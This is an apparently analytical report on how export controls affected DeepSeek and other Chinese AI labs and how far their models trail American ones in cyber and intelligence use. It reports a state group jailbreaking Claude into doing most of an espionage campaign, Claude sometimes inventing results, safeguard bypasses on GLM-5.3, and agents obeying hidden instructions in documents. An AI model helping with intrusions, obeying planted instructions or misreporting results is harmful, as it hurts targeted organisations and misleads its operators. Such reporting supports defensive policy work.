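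Hidden chips could have helped more with the experiments. A developer that can test more ideas may find better algorithms and data, which reduce the compute its final run needs. But DeepSeek could have done much of this testing with legal hardware. If V3's final run accounted for the same share of development spending as OpenAI's, the whole project would have taken about 29 million H800-hours. The 2,048 H800s and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were together as fast as about 5,200 H800s, so they could have done that much computing in less than eight months. V3 was released 19 months after DeepSeek was founded, so DeepSeek could have shared the A100s with the hedge fund's traders and still had enough.

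DeepSeek had far less compute than its American competitors, even with a generous allowance for undisclosed chips. If it had run all 27,700 H100-equivalents in the SemiAnalysis estimate for a full year, the compute would have been worth about $485 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. That is about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. If the estimate's actual H100s are excluded, the share falls to about a sixteenth.

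Adding the 10,000 H100s to the rest of the estimated stock increases DeepSeek's compute 1.6-fold. If DeepSeek's training runs grew in proportion and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, its expected lag would fall by about two months under the lag formula used earlier for algorithmic efficiency. By comparison, the two-year forecast was wrong by about 20 months when R1 came out.

Overlooking the legal chips would have been a much more serious mistake. By the same calculation, an analyst who assumed DeepSeek had only the 2,048 H800s, and so left out the other 15,700 H100-equivalents it could have bought legally, would have overestimated its lag by about ten months.

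## What chip access still predicts

Better algorithms, distillation and undisclosed compute can all make a developer more capable than its known chips suggest. An analyst can account for all three in one formula, but a model's test score shows only their combined effect. The analyst also needs to know how much each contributed, because a developer that depends on rented chips and one that depends on American models will react differently if the United States restricts access to either.

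### The combined estimate

The lag formula used for algorithmic efficiency needs three more factors:

L = ln(R ÷ (e × d × h)) ÷ ln(g × a)

L is still the expected lag in years, R the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's known compute, g the yearly growth of the leader's compute and a the yearly saving from shared algorithms. The new factors describe the follower's own advantages:

- e is how many times as efficient the follower is as the leader.
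- d is how many times more compute the follower would have needed without distillation.
- h is the follower's true compute divided by its known compute.

A factor of 1 means no advantage. If e, d and h are all 1, Epoch AI's January 2025 figures (R = 8.4 and g = 4.8) and a = 2.8 again give a lag of ten months. R1's lag was just over four months, which requires e, d and h to multiply to about 3.3.

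Many combinations of efficiency, distillation and additional chips would have produced the same R1 score. DeepSeek could have been 3.3 times as efficient as its American competitors, with no other advantage. It could have had a 1.5-fold advantage from each of the three sources. Or the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis reported could have provided a 1.6-fold advantage, leaving a factor of about 2.1 for efficiency and distillation together.

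The factors also overlap. If experiments on hidden chips made V3's final run more efficient, an analyst who included the full advantage in both e and h would count it twice.

Even the total of 3.3 is uncertain, because it depends on the assumed trend. In January 2025 Amodei calculated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 needed no special explanation. He assumed that costs fell about fourfold a year, so matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper since Anthropic trained it. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. A cost eight times lower than Sonnet's would therefore have been on trend. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, and Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and both the fourfold trend and the twofold difference are his own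 guesses, but his calculation shows that different assumptions can leave nothing unexplained.

### Two laboratories with the same score

Suppose two Chinese laboratories release equally good models. Each owns chips that supply 10 units of training compute. Laboratory A rents another 10 units abroad, while laboratory B uses better algorithms and distils American models. Multiplying each laboratory's compute by its gains from algorithms and distillation gives both 30 units of effective compute. The leading American laboratory has 120, and its effective compute grows at the rate assumed above.

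| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute from its own chips | 10 | 10 |
| Compute rented abroad | 10 | 0 |
| Efficiency relative to the leader | 1.5 | 2 |
| Gain from distillation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Effective compute | 30 | 30 |
| Expected lag | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Expected lag without rented chips | 9.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Expected lag without American models | 6.4 months | 8.3 months |

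If the United States stops the rentals, laboratory A's next model will be about three months further behind and laboratory B's will be unaffected. If American companies block distillation, B will lose about two months and A will lose nothing. The analyst could not have distinguished the two laboratories using benchmark scores from before the cut-off, but might have done so using rental contracts and records of access to American models.

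These losses are one-off, but a laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing would keep falling further behind. If the leader's compute kept growing 4.8-fold a year and both sides had the same improvements in algorithms, the gap would widen by about seven months every year.

### Did the controls fail?

Nine days after R1 came out, the technology policy scholar John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. American companies could buy more chips when they ran into a problem, so they had less reason to use them carefully. DeepSeek's engineers could not, so they found ways to train good models with less compute. Villasenor expected China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it plenty of compute in addition to the methods it had developed under scarcity. He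 also pointed out that Chinese companies could buy chips on the black market or rent them in other countries.

Jeffrey Ding told the news agency AFP that DeepSeek's success showed US chip controls to be "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models" (Bangkok Post, *DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’ exposes holes in US chip curbs*). He argued from history that no country can keep a general-purpose technology like AI to itself.

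Defenders of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules worked. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, called the company's success largely a delayed effect of the flawed rules of October 2022. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after those rules, although that figure includes chips that few developers use for AI. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND added that without H800s, DeepSeek would have needed H20s, which do 6.7 times less computing. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year instead of two months.

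That would have seriously hindered DeepSeek but not necessarily stopped it. About 14,000 H20s could in principle have done the job in two months, and SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 in hand or on order. Better rules in 2022 would therefore have had to cover the H20 as well, which Lin, Heim and Amodei all wanted to restrict.

The defenders also argued that one good model is a poor measure of what a company gains from having more chips. Lin and Heim wrote that a company with more compute can run more experiments, serve more users, and run a reasoning model for longer on each question. It can also use its models to generate training data for their successors, and apply a rival's efficient methods on a larger scale. Amodei expected the controls to matter most in 2026 and 2027, when he thought the best systems would require millions of chips. He argued that the controls were never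 meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that a buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

Amodei also guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. But most of DeepSeek's were H20s, so the gap he described doubles to a factor of four to six when measured by computing power.

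RAND quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as naming "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint, which supports the defenders on one point. He would gain if the United States lifted the embargo, but the limited size of V3's cluster supports his claim. Villasenor could accept all of this, because a chip shortage can hold a company back and still lead it to use chips more efficiently.

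It is less clear how much scarcity improved DeepSeek's methods. Slow links between chips pushed the company to find ways of hiding communication delays, but V3's overall efficiency was not far from the trend. Villasenor was writing about engineers who had thousands of chips, so Lin and Heim do not refute him by objecting that start-ups with very few chips should lead the field if scarcity drove innovation.

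The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ding said that controls could not prevent a rival from building frontier models, and Allen wrote that they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. The camps differ on whether the delay is long enough to justify the controls. The defenders' argument about timing also gets weaker every year, because the chips that DeepSeek bought in 2023 can explain V3 but not how Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier in 2026.

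### Chinese developers on the shortage in 2026

In January 2026 several leading Chinese researchers spoke about the shortage at a conference hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post. He said that serving customers already took up most of the Chinese companies' compute, while OpenAI and others put enormous resources into next-generation research. Speakers put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

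Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening, because American companies kept many of their models private. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought a Chinese company could be in the lead in three to five years. But he too described Chinese developers as experts at getting the most out of very few GPUs, and said they lacked the willingness to take risks on new ideas.

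These accounts come from people who know their companies' hardware, and they match Lin and Heim's predictions about experiments and customers. Researchers who want bigger budgets have a reason to stress the shortage, however. Tang's pessimism is more striking because Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong that same month and had good reason to sound confident.

Will DePue's evidence links DeepSeek's V4 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek could not legally import. So more than two years after the H800 ban, China's best-known laboratory still went to some trouble to use Nvidia's hardware. This supports the claim that chips matter, but it also counts against the claim that tighter rules would stop Chinese laboratories from using them, whether DeepSeek smuggled the Blackwells or used them abroad.

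*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for Epoch AI, had forecast this preference. It found that developers had used Western hardware for over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, did a third as many operations per second as Nvidia's B200, and its software crashed often. Supply was the larger problem. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese companies legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs that year. Fewer than half of the chips made by Huawei's manufacturer worked, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese competitor TSMC.

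Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips in 2025. On paper, these could do about 10²⁸ operations a year, roughly 3,000 times V3's training compute. But dozens of companies would share them, many would be used to serve customers, and large Huawei clusters had a poor record of keeping their chips in use. The national total is therefore a poor guide to the largest model any one company can train. Blablová and Rahman concluded that Chinese developers could still train frontier models, but at a cost that would put them at a substantial disadvantage for the rest of the decade.

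### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, which earlier rules had left largely unrestricted. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

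The rule regulates chip exports rather than rental contracts. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the computing power is for foreign companies with a Chinese ultimate parent or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

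Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports that it equals about 330 of the newer B200s.

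A Chinese developer that had 750 H100s to itself could have trained V3 in about five months. So the rule would not have prevented a model like V3, but it severely limits the much larger training runs of 2026. Linked data centres that operate as a single cluster count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a big cluster among several buildings. A developer could still use separate sites below the threshold for experiments or for serving customers.

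Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they risk losing access to American chips. The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

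The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement, because suppliers have to find out who ultimately owns their customers' customers. The rule could still change, since the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two Chinese laboratories were having difficulties. The report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), says Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source thought the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

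Moonshot reportedly expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026 (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*), so such a loss would delay Kimi K4 to mid-2027. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to K3, and that Moonshot had since cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

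Moonshot and Z.ai are both looking for substitutes. Moonshot has also stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a stopgap model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

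Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and a single person supplied some of the most important details. Such sources may want to excuse a missed deadline or to show that the rule is harmful or effective. The other news reports mostly repeat Reuters, so they do not confirm its account. Only the missed release has already happened, and the longer delays are forecasts. The forecast for Moonshot assumes that it loses all its overseas compute, which licences or European data centres could prevent.

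The rule also cannot have caused most of Z.ai's delay so far, because it only came into force in the second half of November. The source attributed the delay to distillation, and a model four times the size of its predecessor can also be late for ordinary technical reasons. The causes will be even harder to separate from now on, because the two laboratories are losing access to American models and overseas chips at the same time. A slowdown in 2027 would not show whether they had depended on the models or the chips.

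If Moonshot's interval did double, each of its models would fall further behind the frontier before being replaced. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an update to K3, was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. If every release had that same lag, Moonshot's average lag would be about five months with a new model every six months, and about eight months with a new model every year. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

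### Forecasts and results since January 2025

Chip access has predicted the difference in total computing resources well. The shortage that Lin Junyang described in January 2026 is at least as large as defenders of the export controls had expected. Chip access has also predicted well how many users a Chinese company can serve. DeepSeek suspended new accounts in early 2025, and Alibaba had trouble meeting daily demand a year later. Chinese developers have also kept seeking American chips, as some analysts expected. Chip access probably affects research too, but the evidence comes mostly from the researchers' own statements.

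Compute has predicted the capability lag less well. If American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, the lag formula without any special advantages gives a lag of 11 to 21 months, longer than nearly all measurements since R1. The predicted direction was also wrong. Epoch AI's trends from January 2025 implied that the compute gap would add about four months to the lag by November 2026, but Sebastian Raschka's figures show the lag at release was two months shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for R1. The US government's tests are less favorable to Chinese models, but they do not show a steadily growing lag either.

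Amodei made a similar mistake about reasoning models. He wrote in January 2025 that several companies could build good ones only because the method was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. Nearly two years later, several Chinese companies were still building them. Overseas chips and distillation may have made that possible. If so, effective US restrictions on both could still make his forecast come true.

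Official chip supply has been a poor guide even to the number of chips in China. Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined includes one million, a number Amodei thought would be hard to smuggle.

Chip access also hasn't predicted which Chinese company would do best. In December 2026 Moonshot, which has to rent the chips it trains on, had the best open-weight model, ahead of Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses.

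## Judging cyber and intelligence potential from the corrected estimate

The lag formula estimates how far a laboratory's models trail the frontier in general. A government worried about hacking or espionage needs a narrower estimate, and R1 shows how much the two can differ. In CAISI's tests, R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, about two points below GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. GPT-5 was more than six months newer, but the same age difference applies to both tests.

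### Why a general lag is a poor guide to cyber

A model can get a high overall score because it is strong in mathematics, even if it is weak in programming, as DeepSeek's models have. Breaking into a computer network is more like a long software project than an exam, because it takes many steps that depend on each other and the attacker has to notice mistakes and try something else.

Developers can also improve a model's cyber ability without building a new base model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both versions use the same base model, and that Z.ai attributed all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training exercises. The ExploitBench test gives a model known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages and measures how far it gets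 towards a working attack. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21%. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Even if Z.ai's figure is too high, an analyst counting chips would have had no reason to expect such a jump within two months.

A model's overall lag can also make it look worse at hacking than it is. GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall, but on cyber tasks CAISI found it about level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

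### DeepSeek's cyber scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek's 2025 models on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench covers publicly known flaws in real software. The table includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

| Model | Released | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
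| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.6% | 73.5% |

R1's Cybench score more than doubled with its May update, but V3.1, released in August 2025, was still 29 to 34 percentage points behind GPT-5, which came out the same month. The gap to Opus 4 depended on the test. V3.1 trailed it by 30 points on CVE-Bench but only seven on Cybench. V3.1 also scored lower than gpt-oss on both tests, so a Chinese hacker who wanted to run a model privately that month would have done better with an American one.

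For V4 Pro, CAISI used a harder test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 "capture the flag" challenges in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI reports that V4 Pro solved 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini also solved 32%. V4 Pro's score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran it on only some of the challenges and estimated the full score statistically. But that uncertainty is too small to explain the 39-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month.

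### The British and American tests of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports how far GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lag behind the frontier on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 from five months earlier. This held for GLM-5.2 at every level of difficulty, but only eight tasks were at the expert level, the level that matters most for judging what a government's hackers could gain.

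The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the cyber frontier even when it came out, so V4 Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test.

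AISI puts the lag of the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven of ten.

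The difference was starker on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 may still have had some chance of success, since a model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

The testers called these results preliminary. They ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

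### GLM-5.3 and the lag in autumn 2026

AISI had cautioned that its lag estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 was the first serious test of whether they would.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. AsiaOne also reports that US government testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

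Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, although the two sets of attacks were not identical.

Epoch AI combined several tests into a cyber version of its capabilities index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders in October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

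### Why the cyber lags differ

| Chinese model | Test | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | AISI, separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
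| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber tests | Not specified | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch and CAISI appear to disagree about GLM-5.3 mostly because they count back from different dates. Epoch counted back from mid-October, two months after Z.ai launched the model. If we count back from the launch instead, Epoch's own scores give four to five months, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

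Longer attacks produce longer lags because small weaknesses compound over many steps. If a model succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 19%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one, but the same effect would make a slightly weaker model look much worse on a complete attack than on separate tasks. AISI says it can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks.

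Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever gaining full control, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate progress. An analyst estimating the harm to defenders should look mainly at completed attacks, but the partial score is more useful for predicting what the next model could do.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced over those months. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it matched an American model from four months earlier. But in the meantime Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

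The testing conditions may favour either side. AISI and CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Cyber test scores may also overstate what models could do against private software they have never seen, because models can use code they remember from training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes how Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some of them it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this may not distort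 the comparison between countries much.

### Chinese hackers using American models

Chinese state agencies can also use foreign models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes invented results.

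Outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust because Anthropic holds the account records. The company supports chip controls, so it benefits from stories about Chinese misuse of AI, but this one was also embarrassing because its own product helped the attackers.

The number of chips in China had no bearing on this operation, because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The lag of Chinese models did not limit it either. V3.1 trailed Anthropic's Opus 4 badly on CVE-Bench, so a group that could access Claude had good reason to prefer it. An estimate of a state's cyber potential should therefore start from the best model its hackers can access, whoever made it.

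But access to someone else's model is unreliable. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days, warned the affected organisations and learned how the group worked. Nobody can ban or study a group in this way if it runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines. A state might therefore use an American model when it needs the greatest ability and a Chinese one when secrecy or continuity matters more. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it can't tell how often Chinese groups choose each option.

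American companies have since tried to make such access harder. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple methods got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. But the espionage group had got past Claude's safeguards in 2025, so an analyst should not assume a well-funded agency would give up after simple methods failed.

### Intelligence work

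DeepSeek's models were much closer to the frontier on the language skills needed to translate and summarise intercepted messages. In CAISI's tests on MMMLU, which asks knowledge questions in many languages, R1 scored 82.7%, Opus 4 83.8% and GPT-5 87.7%. MMMLU is only a rough substitute for a test of real intelligence work, but the scores suggest that a lag on cyber tasks need not greatly hinder an agency whose analysts mainly want help with reading.

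The work is also cheap. Summarising a million intercepted messages of 1,000 tokens each, in 100 tokens per message, would cost about $2,100 at the prices CAISI lists for V4 Pro ($1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens). A billion would cost about $2.1 million. An agency handling secrets would use its own computers instead of DeepSeek's service, but the prices give a rough idea of how little computing the work needs. Video, audio and long chains of reasoning would need more. A chip shortage is therefore a much weaker limit on reading intercepts than on training a frontier model.

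DeepSeek's early models were vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in documents they read. NIST reports that AI agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. An intelligence agency reads material written by its opponents, who could use hidden instructions to mislead or sabotage its AI system. Later Chinese models may be safer, since GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack of this kind that CAISI tried.

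### Evidence that the Chinese state uses DeepSeek

Chinese military and security bodies have shown a strong interest in DeepSeek, but the evidence ranges from plans to working systems.

Procurement notices show what an organisation wants to buy. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year in which People's Liberation Army (PLA) units mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered the system, or that it worked. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek took part, because any contractor can download the company's models.

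Research papers and patents show what somebody has tried or proposed. Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. This claim about speed doesn't establish that the assessments were good or that a commander has ever relied on one.

There is less evidence of actual use, and it is less dramatic. The South China Morning Post reported in early 2025 that a PLA hospital had installed DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that reportedly used DeepSeek's AI to drive itself, which shows that a prototype exists but not that soldiers have it.

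The senior US official who in June 2025 accused DeepSeek of using shell companies also told Reuters that it had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, beyond letting them use its public models. The official said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers, and that it shared information about its users with China's surveillance apparatus. Reuters could not verify the procurement figure, and DeepSeek did not respond. The official may have had classified evidence, but the public evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that parts of the Chinese military have adopted DeepSeek's models for some tasks and want them for many more. The models' value for intelligence work remains unknown.

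### A worked assessment

Suppose an analyst in early December 2026 has to judge how good an AI model Chinese state hackers can use. The public models set a lower bound, because Chinese agencies can download them too. By Epoch's scores, GLM-5.3 is level with the best American models from mid-March to mid-April, about eight months earlier. For long attacks, the analyst might add three months, the extra lag that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on the simulated network. The hackers can therefore use a model at least as good as the best American models from eight to 11 months earlier.

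The true lag is probably shorter, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 are newer. Raschka's general measure put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in early December, and its cyber ability might lag by the same amount. But the general lag is a poor guide to the cyber lag, so the analyst should treat three months as an optimistic figure for the hackers and three to eight months as the likely range.

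The estimate should also allow for unreleased models. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 two months before releasing it, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A state agency with early access might therefore be up to about three months ahead of the public. American companies have unreleased models too, so this allowance raises the estimate of what Chinese hackers can do but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between the countries.

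An agency could also train a public model further on its own hacking data. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that further training can improve a model a lot in two months without a new base model. R1's reasoning training also took only a small fraction of V3's compute. But Z.ai employs some of China's best AI engineers, and an agency might not have people who could do the same.

| Part of the estimate | Judgement | Confidence | What would change it |
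|---|---|---|---|
| Public Chinese models | At least as good as American models from 8 to 11 months ago | High | New tests showing that GLM-5.3 relied mostly on memory |
| Newest public models | Probably 3 to 8 months behind | Moderate | Independent cyber tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 |
| Unreleased models | Up to 3 months ahead of the public ones | Low | Leaks, or laboratories withholding models for longer |
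| Specially trained models | Possibly much better at particular tasks | Moderate that it is possible, low that it has happened | Attacks beyond the ability of any public model |
| American models | No lag while access lasts | High that it has happened, low on how often | More disclosures, or tighter checks on customers |

The assessment might read as follows. Chinese state hackers almost certainly have a model as good at cyber tasks as the best American ones from early 2026. They probably have one that is three to eight months behind the public frontier, and they may have used the frontier models themselves for some operations. They may also have a secret Chinese model that equals the best public American one, but this is unlikely.

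The ranges come from measurements, but the confidence levels are judgements that another analyst could reasonably make differently. They are still more useful than the old estimate. In December 2026, someone who assumed a two-year lag would place Chinese cyber ability at the level of American models from December 2024, which is 13 to 16 months behind the minimum given by the public models.

The number of attacks China could run is a separate question from the quality of its models. AISI estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $46,000, a trivial sum for a state. China's chip shortage would matter only if its agencies ran enormous numbers of agents continuously or had to compete with commercial users for chips.

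The damage the hackers could do is even harder to estimate. The simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and every model started with access to them. AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. The espionage group had human experts and one of the best models in the world, but still broke into only a few of its 30 targets.

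The minimum also goes out of date, especially if Chinese laboratories stop publishing their best models. An analyst should then widen the range rather than conclude that progress has stopped.

### Overestimating a rival after a surprise

People who have badly underestimated a rival may overestimate it the next time. CAISI put GLM-5.3 four months behind, and the model completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's simulated attacks. But at launch, Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anyone who relied on that figure would have concluded that China had drawn level in hacking.

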